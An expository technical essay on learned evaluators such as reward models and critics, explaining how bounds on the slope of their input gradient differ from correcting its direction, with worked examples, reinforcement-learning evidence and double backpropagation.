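# Limiting the slope of a learned evaluator and correcting the direction of its gradient

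## Size and direction in the gradient of a learned score

A learned evaluator is a function, in most current systems a neural network, that takes an input, an action or a finished output and returns one number as its score. Engineers fit it to examples when the quantity they care about is slow to measure or impossible to write down. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of images to predict how much people would like a new image. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a critic predicts how much reward will follow an action. A surrogate is a fast approximation to a slow simulation or laboratory test. The score always stands in for an intended objective, the quantity the designers want to increase, and never matches it perfectly.

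A differentiable evaluator can be used to improve candidates as well as rank them. Its gradient describes how the score would change if each part of a candidate changed slightly, and an optimiser can use this to raise the score. Some techniques limit the size of the gradient. Others try to make it point in a direction that raises the intended objective. Because both act on the same vector, it is easy to credit one with an effect that only the other can have.

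Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, give a clear case of the procedure. Their image generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise over, here, fifty steps. A reward model scores the finished image. The computer finds the derivative of the score with respect to the image, then uses the chain rule to carry that derivative back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights, and moves the weights so that the score goes up. In symbols, if the generator with weights φ produces the image x, the evaluator gives it the score E(x), and J is the matrix of derivatives of x with respect to φ, then

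∇<sub>φ</sub>E = Jᵀ ∇<sub>x</sub>E.

*ImageReFL* (2025) reports that this whole family of methods uses the same recipe, with the negated reward as the loss. The recipe requires a differentiable reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that users of a physical simulator therefore have to train a differentiable stand-in, even when the simulator already gives accurate scores.

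In many robot-control systems, the network that chooses actions, called the actor, learns from its critic by the same calculation, known as the deterministic policy gradient. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) stress in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* that the actor's improvement depends only on the derivative of the critic's predicted value with respect to the action, not on the value itself. A critic that overestimates every action by exactly 1,000 therefore trains the actor perfectly well. A much smaller error in value can do more harm if it changes the derivative. Suppose the intended objective is V(x) = x and the evaluator has learned E(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The score is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11 when the true derivative is always 1, and it has the wrong sign for nearly half of all x.

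Ascending a learned score can go wrong in practice. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to score highly on a predictor of aesthetic ratings, using prompts naming 45 common animals. The images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture, a failure they call reward hacking. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) likewise reports that over-optimising a reward made the generator lose diversity. We cannot tell from either result whether the evaluator's gradient was too large or pointed in the wrong direction.

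### Slope and ascent direction

The input gradient of an evaluator is the vector of derivatives of its score with respect to the thing being scored, with one entry per pixel or per component of the action. It differs from the gradient with respect to the evaluator's own weights, which matters only during training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes the input gradient as a first-order account of how the model behaves near one input. A saliency map displays this gradient as an image, usually with the absolute value of each entry shown as brightness. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a bright pixel could be one that the optimiser should lighten or darken.

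A non-zero input gradient has a length and a direction. Its length is the slope, which for a gradient of (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the gradient by its slope gives the ascent direction, here (0.6, 0.8), along which the score rises fastest. Multiplying every score by ten makes the slope ten times larger but leaves the direction unchanged. More generally, any increasing transformation of the score preserves the direction, though it can change the slope. For example, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a classifier's probability for a class and the logarithm of that probability have the same ascent direction at every input, though their slopes can differ greatly. Ross and colleagues observed that probability gradients are sharpest near the boundary between classes, while log-probability gradients vary less within each region.

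The Lipschitz constant of a scoring function is the smallest K for which the scores of any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that on a convex domain, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function equals its largest slope at any point. A bound on the slope across the domain therefore also bounds the Lipschitz constant. They also prove that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants, so three layers with constant 2 make a network with a constant of at most 8. Spectral normalisation uses this result by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. A gradient penalty instead adds a term to the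 training loss that grows when the slope at sampled inputs exceeds a chosen value or, in some versions, differs from it in either direction.

### What one step does to the intended objective

Write g for the evaluator's input gradient at x and h for the gradient of the intended objective V at the same point. For a small displacement Δ, the first-order Taylor expansion is

V(x + Δ) = V(x) + h·Δ + terms that shrink faster than Δ.

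Plain gradient ascent with step size η makes the displacement Δ = ηg. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them, which gives

change in V ≈ η × (slope of the evaluator) × (slope of V) × cos θ.

The angle θ is the directional error, and its cosine alone determines whether the step helps or harms, because the first three factors can't be negative and only scale the effect. Suppose η = 0.01, the evaluator has slope 2 and the intended objective has slope 5. The step then raises V by 0.05 at an angle of 60° and lowers it by 0.05 at 120°. Halving the evaluator's slope halves both changes to 0.025. At exactly 90° the first-order effect is zero, so the result depends on the neglected terms.

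The formula multiplies the evaluator's slope by η, so at a single point, making the evaluator uniformly flatter has the same effect as taking a smaller step. Some optimisers rescale every step to a fixed length, so how steep the evaluator is no longer affects the step.

Across many points, however, the slope also weights each point's effect on V. Suppose the evaluator has slope 1 and cosine 0.9 at one input, slope 10 and cosine −0.5 at another, and V has slope 1 at both. The average cosine is 0.2, but the two steps together change V by η × (0.9 − 5) = −4.1η, because the evaluator is steepest where its direction is wrong. An average cosine reported without the slopes can hide this loss.

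A second complication arises when the optimiser changes a generator's weights instead of the image or action itself. The step in weight space is ηJᵀg, and the first-order change in V becomes η (Jᵀg)·(Jᵀh). Both gradients have now passed back through the generator, which can change the angle between them. If g = (2, −1) and h = (1, 1), their dot product is 1, so a direct step on x raises V. Now suppose the generator has two weights, one per feature, and the second feature responds twice as strongly to its weight as the first does. The gradients become (2, −2) and (1, 2), their dot product is −2, and the step lowers V. The generator also affects the gradient's size. Clark and colleagues found that gradients carried back through all fifty denoising steps can explode, and that the generator trained better when gradients were carried back through only the last few steps.

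### Four measures of directional error

Measuring directional error requires the gradient of V, and designers who had that gradient would seldom need an evaluator. Researchers can compute it in a simulator or an artificial task, but elsewhere they need a substitute, such as a record of where people look in an image. The choice of measure also matters. In the table, the true gradient is h = (4, 2, 1), and four evaluators have different gradients, g. The last column gives g·h, the first-order change in V divided by η.

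| Evaluator's gradient | Cosine | Length of the difference g − h | Signs that agree | Rank correlation of absolute values | Change in V ÷ η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 6, 3) | 1 | 9.2 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 63 |
| (−4, −2, −1) | −1 | 9.2 | 0 of 3 | 1 | −21 |
| (1, 2, 4) | 0.57 | 4.2 | 3 of 3 | −1 | 12 |
| (−4, 2, 1) | −0.52 | 8.0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | −11 |

The cosine necessarily has the same sign as the effect in every row. It does not measure either slope, and it is undefined where either gradient is zero.

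The length of the difference between g and h mixes size with direction. It is the same for a gradient with the right direction and triple the slope as for one with the right slope that points exactly backwards. If the difference is shorter than h, the angle between g and h must be below 90°, and the step raises V to first order. The converse does not hold. (The third row meets this condition, since h has length 4.6.) The length of the difference is also useful in proofs. D'Oro and Jaśkowski show that the error in an actor's training gradient is at most a constant times the average length of the difference between the critic's action gradient and the true one. The constant contains 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ multiplies the weight of a reward for each further time step. With a γ of 0.99 that factor is 100, so the critic's gradient has to be very accurate for the bound to be small.

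Counting the signs that agree ignores the size of every entry. In the last row, two of the three signs are right, but V still falls because the wrong one belongs to the feature that matters most. Signs do determine the step of an optimiser that moves every feature by the same amount, up or down. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) uses a bound for such steps that weights each mistake by its size. Without the averaging over noisy batches of data, the bound guarantees that the first-order gain, per unit of step, is at least the sum of the absolute entries of the true gradient minus twice the sum of the absolute errors. The bound is conservative. For the evaluator (1, 2, 4) it is 7 − 12 = −5, which guarantees no gain, though a sign step would gain the full 7.

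Rank correlation measures only whether two lists put the features in the same order. Researchers use it to compare a saliency map with a human map of the important regions, and the table assumes the most favourable case, in which people rank the features exactly as the true derivatives do. Because the measure discards the signs, the slope and the spacing between ranks, the evaluator that points backwards gets the highest possible score and one whose step would raise V gets the lowest. A good score is evidence that an evaluator responds to the right parts of an input, but not of which way the optimiser will push them.

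### Units and the meaning of "steepest"

The angle between two gradients depends on the units of the features. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, with cosine 0. Suppose the second feature is a length, and we convert it from centimetres to millimetres. The score now changes a tenth as much per unit of that feature, so the same two functions at the same point have gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosine is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, which corresponds to an angle of about 11°.

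A change of units can even move the angle between two gradients across 90°. The earlier pair (2, −1) and (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.32. With the second feature in units ten times larger, the gradients are (2, −10) and (1, 10), and the cosine is −0.96. The sign changes because gradient ascent in the new units takes a different physical step, mostly along the second feature, where the two functions disagree.

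Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, call this the unit problem. They warn that dividing each variable by its mean or maximum removes the units but introduces an equally arbitrary constant. They show that the path of steepest descent on the same cost also depends on whether a bell curve is described by its mean and standard deviation, its mean and variance, or its mean and precision (one over the variance). All three paths lower the cost, but the choice of path may matter much more when an evaluator is accurate in some regions and wrong in others. The difficulty is milder for images because every pixel has the same unit, whereas an action that combines a steering angle with a braking force has no natural common scale.

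The steepest direction is the one that gives the greatest rise for a step of fixed length, so it depends on the norm, the way of measuring length. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) works out the consequences for optimisers that adjust a network's weights, and the same algebra applies to inputs.

- Under the Euclidean norm, the ordinary straight-line length, the steepest unit step is (0.95, 0.32), along the gradient, and it raises the score by 3.16.
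- If the length of a step is its largest single entry, the steepest step is (1, 1), the vector of signs, with a rise of 4.
- If the length is the sum of the absolute entries, the steepest step is (1, 0), which changes only the most influential feature and gains 3.

The rise per unit step is the slope, so the slope also depends on the norm. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) proves the general result that the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of the gradient's dual norm. The dual norm is this best rise per unit step. This evaluator would satisfy a slope bound of 3.5 under the first and third norms but violate it under the second.

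The choice between the Euclidean step and the sign step can determine whether the intended objective V increases. If V has gradient (1, −2) at this point, the Euclidean step raises it by 0.32 and the sign step lowers it by 1, although both raise the evaluator's score. Practical optimisers differ in this way. Bernstein and Newhouse show that Adam, the optimiser Clark and colleagues used, reduces to sign steps on the weights when its running averages are switched off.

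The quantity h·Δ, the first-order effect on V of the displacement the optimiser actually makes, stays the same under every change of units. When the optimiser works through a generator, the output's units cancel from Jᵀg and Jᵀh for the same reason, and the angle between those two vectors depends instead on how the generator's weights are scaled.

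## What a bound on slope guarantees and what it leaves open

A slope bound L requires the evaluator's input gradient to have length at most L at every point. The bound is useful, but on its own it gives no information about error in the gradient's direction.

1. Multiplying a score E by a positive constant c multiplies its slope by c and leaves its ascent direction unchanged.
2. The scores cE rank all candidates exactly as E does, so they have the same maxima.
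3. If the largest slope of E is a finite number K, then (L/K)E has a slope of at most L everywhere.
4. Every evaluator of finite slope therefore has a copy that meets the bound and climbs the same path, and the bound alone excludes no direction.

A bound on an evaluator's slope does not limit the error in its gradient's direction. If the intended objective V has a slope of at most 1 and the evaluator is E = −100V, dividing E by 100 gives an evaluator that meets a slope bound of 1, but its directional error is still 180° everywhere. Similarly, if Clark and colleagues had divided their aesthetic score by a thousand, the near-identical animal pictures that their generator collapsed into would have ranked just as high.

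Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, make the same argument about classifiers. Dividing a network's output by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundary (the set of inputs where the predicted class switches), accuracy and resistance to small perturbations. To show how little the bound restricts the boundary, they trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with the labels assigned at random. The network reproduced 99.96% of the labels. Random labels have no pattern, so it had to bend its boundary around individual photographs.

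The argument holds only if K is finite, which it is for ordinary networks, but nobody has to know its value. Computing K exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The shrunken copy must also be available to the designer, and some ways of enforcing a bound exclude functions that satisfy it. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) reports that the common methods tend to make networks less expressive, and proposes an architecture that can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example. A ReLU network, whose units pass positive inputs through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, cannot fit |x| if every layer's weight matrix has a norm of at most 1.

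Such a network can fit |x|/2, though, which has the same ascent direction as |x|. Any plain ReLU network can be limited in the same way without changing the direction of its gradient. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm, and each bias by the product of the norms up to and including its layer, only divides the output by a constant.

The scaled-down copy is less useful in regression, where the network must predict actual values, and Béthune and colleagues concede that a slope bound reduces expressiveness there. A critic that correctly predicts a reward of 500 is wrong after we divide its output by 100. In classification, a larger temperature τ, a constant that multiplies the score inside the loss, can make up for a smaller scale. Scaling a network from slope 5 down to slope 1 leaves the loss unchanged if τ rises from 1 to 5. The paper attributes part of the poor reputation of slope-bounded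 classifiers to people leaving τ at 1. With an adjusted temperature, its small network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. Reward models commonly learn from pairwise choices by applying the same logistic loss to the difference between two scores, so a larger temperature can make up for a smaller scale there too.

### Limits on change and on error

If an evaluator has slope bound L₁, moving a candidate by a distance s changes its score by at most L₁s. A plain gradient step with step size η moves the candidate at most ηL₁. If V also has a slope bound, L₂, one step can therefore raise or lower V by at most ηL₁L₂. With η = 0.01, L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 5, a step can lower V by at most 0.1. Without the bound on the evaluator's slope, a spike of slope 1,000 could move the candidate ten units in one step.

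This protection matters most when the evaluator is steepest where it is wrong. The earlier evaluator that lost 4.1η over two inputs had slope 1 and cosine 0.9 at one, and slope 10 and cosine −0.5 at the other. If training lowers the steeper slope to 1 and changes nothing else, the two steps raise V by η(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4η. Dividing the whole score by ten would also meet the bound, but V would still fall by 0.41η. Training under a slope penalty can do better than rescaling because it can flatten the evaluator more at some inputs than at others.

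The bound also limits how fast the evaluator's error can grow. Suppose the score is within ε of V at some point x₀, and x lies at distance d from it. Between the two points the score can change by at most L₁d and V by at most L₂d, so

|E(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε + (L₁ + L₂)d.

With ε = 0.1, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 2, the error half a unit away is at most 1.6. Designers can choose L₁, but they usually have to guess L₂, which is a property of the intended objective. Reducing L₁ has limited value because a constant score, with L₁ = 0, has the smallest bound but no ascent direction.

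With accuracy known only at x₀, the inequality can never guarantee that moving away from x₀ was an improvement, because the score can rise by at most L₁d over a distance d, which is less than the error the inequality allows. It can guarantee an improvement when the new candidate lies within a distance r of a second accurate point. In that case, V has risen by at least the rise in score minus (2ε + (L₁ + L₂)r). With the same ε and slopes and r = 0.2, any rise in score above 0.8 is a real improvement. The bound therefore supports comparisons between candidates that are close to data, but it does not show which way to move from one of them.

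All of this assumes that the bound holds along the whole path. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) points out that a penalty in the loss usually keeps performance high but, unlike a limit on every layer, does not directly control the Lipschitz constant.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning and imitation

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from recorded data without letting it try new actions. The critic must score actions that aren't in the data, and no later experience corrects its mistakes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, mixed expert recordings of simulated robots with recordings of random behaviour. On a walking task, the established method TD3+BC scored 98.8 with 10% random data and 14.2 with 30%. The failures coincided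 with critics that had become extremely steep with respect to the action. To limit this steepness, they put a gradient penalty on the critic, proportional to [max(0, slope − 1)]².

They paired this penalty with constraint relaxation, which weakens the pull towards recorded actions that the critic rates poorly. With 50% random data, the combination raised the walking score from 8.6 to 104.4, about what TD3+BC achieves on pure expert data. In separate tests of the two parts on data with 30% and 50% random behaviour, the penalty stabilised the critic and prevented complete collapse, and the relaxation brought performance back to expert level. With 10% random data there was no collapse, and relaxation worked without the penalty. The score of 104.4 therefore overstates the effect of limiting slope alone.

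Gao and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that bounds the critic's slope based on how sharply the immediate reward changes with the action. As they state it, the theorem omits reward that an action earns by changing the next state. Suppose each action permanently shifts a robot's position, and the reward at each moment is proportional to the robot's current position. The immediate reward does not depend on the current action, so the theorem gives a limit of zero, even though the action affects every later reward. A slope limit of 1 worked in these experiments, but we have no reason to expect the true objective's slope to stay within it.

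The strongest claim for slope bounds comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. A classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent's reward is computed from the classifier's output. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) call a slope-limited reward a "sine qua non" when the agent learns off-policy, meaning from stored experience collected by earlier versions of itself. Without a gradient penalty, their simulated robots collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly, and a gradient penalty brought the agents close to expert performance. Agents that learned only from fresh experience reached peak performance without the penalty, and on two of the five robots they reached it sooner than with the penalty.

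These agents receive the discriminator's output as a number and never follow its gradient. A critic learns to predict the total of those numbers. Blondé and colleagues argue that the discriminator overfits, creating narrow reward peaks at the expert's recorded actions. Because the critic trains partly on its own later predictions, the peaks spread into it and then mislead the policy. Smoothing the critic was not enough to prevent this, since the failed runs already added noise to the critic's target actions, which for small noise is roughly equivalent to penalising the critic's slope. Their experiment is good evidence that a steep reward can ruin a critic's training, but it does not test whether limiting an evaluator's slope makes its gradient point in the right direction.

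A slope limit on the reward also does not carry over unchanged to the value that a critic estimates. Blondé and colleagues derive a limit for that value, but one step of their proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point the same way. For example, if a state s never changes and the reward is δs at every step, the value is δs/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the slope of this value is 100δ, but their formula gives a limit of only about 7δ.

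They also measured how well the penalty kept the slope within the limit, using a quantity that equals 1 where the slope is within it and falls towards 0 as the excess grows. Along the agent's own behaviour, this quantity stayed close to 1 when they applied the penalty at points between the agent's and the expert's samples. It settled between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the robot, when they applied the penalty at noisy copies of either set of samples, and was near 0 without any penalty. The earlier guarantees therefore hold only near the points where the designer applies the penalty.

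A much larger study weakens the claim that a bound on slope is necessary. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties did only slightly worse, about as well as two standard methods that do not target slope, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights). On the four easiest robots, all of which Blondé and colleagues had also used, agents performed excellently with no explicit regulariser. The best learning rate for an unregularised discriminator was about a hundredth or less of the best rate for the agent, so slow training seems to provide some of the same benefit as regularisation.

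Blondé and colleagues respond that dropout and weight decay also encourage smaller slopes, though less directly. That is plausible, but it greatly weakens the claim that a slope bound is necessary, since the discriminator may need only some form of regularisation, not a slope bound specifically. Regularisation did matter on the harder tasks, and it mattered more with human demonstrations than with ones generated by a trained program.

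The evidence is thinner for critics. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation appeared to help the discriminator and made no noticeable difference to the value network, though without a rigorous test of either. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a large improvement from normalising the network that estimates action values, but attributes it to changed optimisation dynamics rather than a smoother function. A related thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), supports this explanation by showing that changing only the optimiser matched and sometimes exceeded the gains from spectral normalisation. A performance gain under a slope constraint is therefore weak evidence that the slope itself was the problem.

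### Accurate values do not fix the direction

An obvious objection to the rescaling argument is that nobody trains a critic and then shrinks it. Training fits the score to measured values of V, so a copy at a tenth of the height would fit badly. Perhaps accurate values and a slope bound together guarantee a correct gradient. The earlier example of an accurate score with a useless gradient, x + 0.01 sin(1000x), seems to support this, since its slope reaches 11 and a bound of 1 would exclude it.

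A gentler wave escapes the bound. Let V(x) = 0.3x and

E(x) = 0.3x + ε sin(0.7x/ε).

The score is never wrong by more than ε. Its derivative is 0.3 + 0.7 cos(0.7x/ε), which ranges from −0.4 to 1, so the slope never exceeds 1. The derivative is negative wherever the cosine is below −3/7, which is about 36% of all x. Making ε smaller makes the values more accurate and the waves shorter, but the derivative is still negative over the same fraction of x.

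| Largest error ε | Largest slope | Points with the wrong sign | Distance between peaks of the score | Fastest change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 36% | 0.90 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 36% | 0.090 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 36% | 0.0090 | 490 |

An optimiser taking very small steps climbs to the nearest peak of the score and stops. It moves forward by less than 6ε if the score's gradient has the right sign at the start, and it moves backwards and lowers V if the sign is wrong. Comparing scores at two points farther apart is a much better way to find the right direction than taking the derivative at a single point. If the points are more than 2ε/0.3, or about 6.7ε, apart, their scores are always in the right order, because V differs between them by more than the two errors can offset.

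*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that, on any bounded region, networks with one hidden layer and slope bound L can come arbitrarily close to any function with the same bound, as measured by the largest difference in value. The wavy score can also be made arbitrarily close to the straight line in this sense while its gradient still differs, so a theorem of this kind does not guarantee accurate gradients.

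The example depends on the gap between V's slope of 0.3 and the bound of 1. Over a long stretch, an accurate score must rise at an average rate of about 0.3. If it can rise no faster than 1, it must rise on at least about 30% of the stretch, but its slope could have the wrong sign on up to 70%. With a bound of exactly 0.3, it would have to rise almost everywhere. So a slope bound close to the true slope, combined with accurate values, restricts the gradient's direction. To use this, designers would have to know how steep V is, and V would have to be about equally steep everywhere. If V has slope 0.3 in one region and 3 in another, a bound loose enough for the score to fit the steeper region would also allow large waves in the shallower one.

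### Adding a limit on curvature

The last column of the table shows that each time the error shrank by a factor of ten, the gradient changed direction ten times as fast. A curvature bound prevents this problem by limiting how fast the gradient can change from place to place.

Let e = E − V be the error. Suppose that |e| ≤ ε throughout a region, and that the gradient of e changes by at most β per unit of distance. Pick a point x and let s be the length of the error's gradient there. If we walk a distance t in the direction of that gradient, the error starts by rising at rate s, and the rate can fall by at most β per unit of distance, so the error rises by at least ts − βt²/2. Walking the same distance the opposite way lowers it by at least the same amount. The errors at the two ends therefore differ by at least 2ts − βt². But both errors lie between −ε and ε, so they can differ by at most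 2ε. Rearranging gives

s ≤ ε/t + βt/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2ε/β), where it equals √(2εβ). The evaluator's input gradient therefore differs from V's by at most √(2εβ) at any point where the region extends at least √(2ε/β) in both directions. Near the boundary, where the region may extend far enough on only one side, the same reasoning gives a weaker bound of 2√(εβ), provided the region extends at least 2√(ε/β) on that side.

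If the gradient error is smaller than the slope of V, the directional error is below 90°, and its sine is at most the ratio of gradient error to slope. Suppose V has slope 0.3 and β = 1. Any ε below 0.045 then guarantees a direction that raises V to first order, and ε = 0.001 limits the directional error to about 9°. The gradient error is bounded by √(2εβ), so halving the bound requires values four times as accurate. For the wavy score, β is 0.49/ε, so the bound stays at 0.99 however small ε becomes. This exceeds the slope of 0.3, so the bound doesn't guarantee an ascent direction.

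A curvature bound alone would be as uninformative as a slope bound, because multiplying a score by 0.01 also divides its curvature by 100. Requiring accurate values rules out this rescaling. β describes the error, so it depends on the curvature of both the evaluator and V, and designers must assume something about V that they can't check. Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy no curvature bound, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Smooth activation functions avoid these jumps.

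The slope bound does have a part in this. Designers know the error only at the points where they have data, and the derivation needs a limit on the error everywhere nearby. If every point in the region lies within r of a data point where the error is at most ε₀, the error-growth inequality gives ε = ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)r throughout. The gradient error is then at most

√(2β(ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)r)).

With β = 1, ε₀ = 0.001, L₁ + L₂ = 1.3 and r = 0.01, the bound on the gradient error is 0.17. If the true slope is 0.3, the gradient's direction is off by at most about 34°.

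Data this dense is realistic for one or two features but not for many. Placing a data point within 0.1 of every point in a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 takes at least about four billion data points. The most complex robot that Blondé and colleagues simulated has 17 action components and 376 state components. In such spaces, the inequality explains why accurate values can coexist with bad gradients, but it can't be used to certify a critic. A separate difficulty is knowing how far a direction remains correct once an optimiser leaves the data.

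### When the scale of the score matters

The rescaling argument concerns only the path, and rescaling may still change how fast a practical optimiser moves along it and where it stops. In plain gradient ascent, a uniformly flatter score acts like a smaller step size, so a designer who tunes the step size undoes the rescaling without noticing.

Adam undoes it automatically. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square, and moves the weight by

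η m/(√v + 10⁻⁸)

apart from a correction for the first few steps. Multiplying the score by c multiplies both m and √v by c, and the factor cancels except for the tiny constant in the denominator. If typical gradients are around 0.01, shrinking the score a thousandfold changes the steps by about 0.1%. A team that fine-tunes a generator with Adam, on the score alone, gets almost no protection from a uniformly flatter reward model.

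Scale does matter when the score competes with something else. Many fine-tuning methods subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the generator's distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. They maximise the average score minus λ times the divergence. Replacing E with cE gives

c × average E − λ × KL = c × (average E − (λ/c) × KL),

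so shrinking the score tenfold has the same optimum as making the penalty ten times stronger. At that optimum, the probability of each output is its original probability times e<sup>E/λ</sup>, rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely, their scores differ by 2, and λ = 1. The generator ends up producing the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. With the score divided by ten, it does so 55% of the time. That is a real restraint on a bad evaluator and an equal restraint on a good one, and changing λ would have achieved it directly. Adam does not undo this effect, because only one of the two competing terms has shrunk.

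The results of Gao and colleagues cannot be explained entirely by the slope penalty shrinking the critic and so strengthening the pull towards the data. Their controllers also balance a critic against staying close to recorded behaviour, but in TD3+BC the actor maximises the critic's score divided by the average absolute score, minus the squared distance to the recorded action, so a constant factor in the critic cancels. BEAR-QL, the other method they improved, maximises the score subject to a fixed limit on distance from the data, so a constant factor does not change the solution there either. Nor could dividing the critic by a constant explain their finding that the penalised critic gave expert actions clearly different values from random ones, while the unpenalised critic failed to do so even when the controller was performing well.

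## How double backpropagation trains a network on its own input gradient

Gao and colleagues kept their critic from becoming too steep by adding a penalty on its slope to the training loss. Reducing this penalty requires the derivative of the slope with respect to every weight. Ordinary backpropagation finds only how the weights affect the output, so training on an input gradient requires a longer calculation called double backpropagation.

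1. A forward pass computes the score E(x).
2. A backward pass carries the derivative of the score back through the layers to the input, which gives the input gradient g.
3. A loss P(g) turns that vector into a single number, such as its squared length.
4. A second backward pass finds the derivative of that number with respect to every weight.

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats steps 1 and 2 together as the forward pass of a network twice as deep. The second backward pass has to go back through both, because the weights take part in both. For a single weight w, the chain rule gives

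∂P/∂w = Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂P/∂g<sub>i</sub>) × ∂²E/∂w∂x<sub>i</sub>.

The last factor is a mixed derivative, which measures how much the score's sensitivity to feature i changes when w changes. A network with a million weights and a thousand features has a billion mixed derivatives, but the second pass computes only their weighted sums and never stores them all.

The network f(x) = v·tanh(wx) has one feature and two weights, here v = 2 and w = 1.5. Its slope at x = 0 is vw = 3, so a squared-slope penalty is 9. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the slope is 6. The slope changes by w = 1.5 per unit of v and by v = 2 per unit of w, so the derivatives of the penalty are 6 × 1.5 = 9 for v and 6 × 2 = 12 for w. A descent step of size 0.01 moves v to 1.91 and w to 1.38, which reduces the slope to about 2.64. The score at x = 0 is zero for any weights, so a loss on the score at that point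 could not have changed them.

The same penalty has a different effect at x = 1, where the tanh curve has begun to flatten and the slope is only 0.542. A larger w would flatten the curve further there, so the step raises w. This lowers the slope at x = 1 to 0.537 but raises the slope at x = 0 from 3 to 3.009. A penalty can therefore lower the slope at a training point by making the function steeper elsewhere.

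Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, considered an extreme version of this problem, in which a network is flat around every training point and jumps in between. They report that such solutions were hard to find by training on both real and synthetic data. This is reassuring for inputs that resemble the training set, but less so for other inputs, because the penalty in Blondé and colleagues' imitation experiments worked only near the points where they applied it.

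### The loss decides what the method controls

Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced double backpropagation to help a character recogniser cope with characters outside its training set. They wanted small changes in the input to cause as little change as possible in the output. Their 1992 journal paper, as Etmann presents it, minimises

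loss + λ‖∇<sub>x</sub> loss‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They reported better generalisation, though Varga and colleagues note that slow hardware restricted the tests to networks with two hidden layers.

This penalty is smallest when the gradient is zero and favours no direction, so the original method controls the gradient's size. Double backpropagation is only a way to compute derivatives, although people often class it as a way to shape a gradient's direction. The loss in step 3 determines what the derivatives are used for. Flake and Pearlmutter make this explicit in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* with a more general loss, which for a single score is ½‖g − a‖², where the user can set the vector a to anything. They treat Drucker and Le Cun's penalty as a special case.

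The linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ shows the difference. Its input gradient is its weight vector, (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose we leave out the data-fitting term and train on the gradient alone.

| Loss on the gradient | Where training ends | Final length | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | (0, 0) | 0 | none on the way |
| (Length − 1)² | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0° |
| Square of the second component | (3, 0) | 3 | 53° |
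| Squared distance from (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 2.2 | 63° |

With the squared length as the loss, a step of size 0.1 multiplies both weights by 0.8, giving (2.4, 3.2) and then (1.92, 2.56). The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. A loss with a target length of 1 stops the shrinking early and also leaves the direction unchanged. If the intended objective had gradient (3, −4), the directional error would stay at 106° under either loss for as long as the evaluator's gradient was nonzero.

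The other two losses do change the gradient's direction. One penalizes chosen components of the gradient, using annotation masks to mark features that should not affect the score. The other, Sobolev training, fits the network to known derivatives as well as values, so the gradient is trained to match a target vector. When the loss also includes a data-fitting term, the final gradient is a compromise between the terms, and even a penalty on size alone may change its direction as a side effect.

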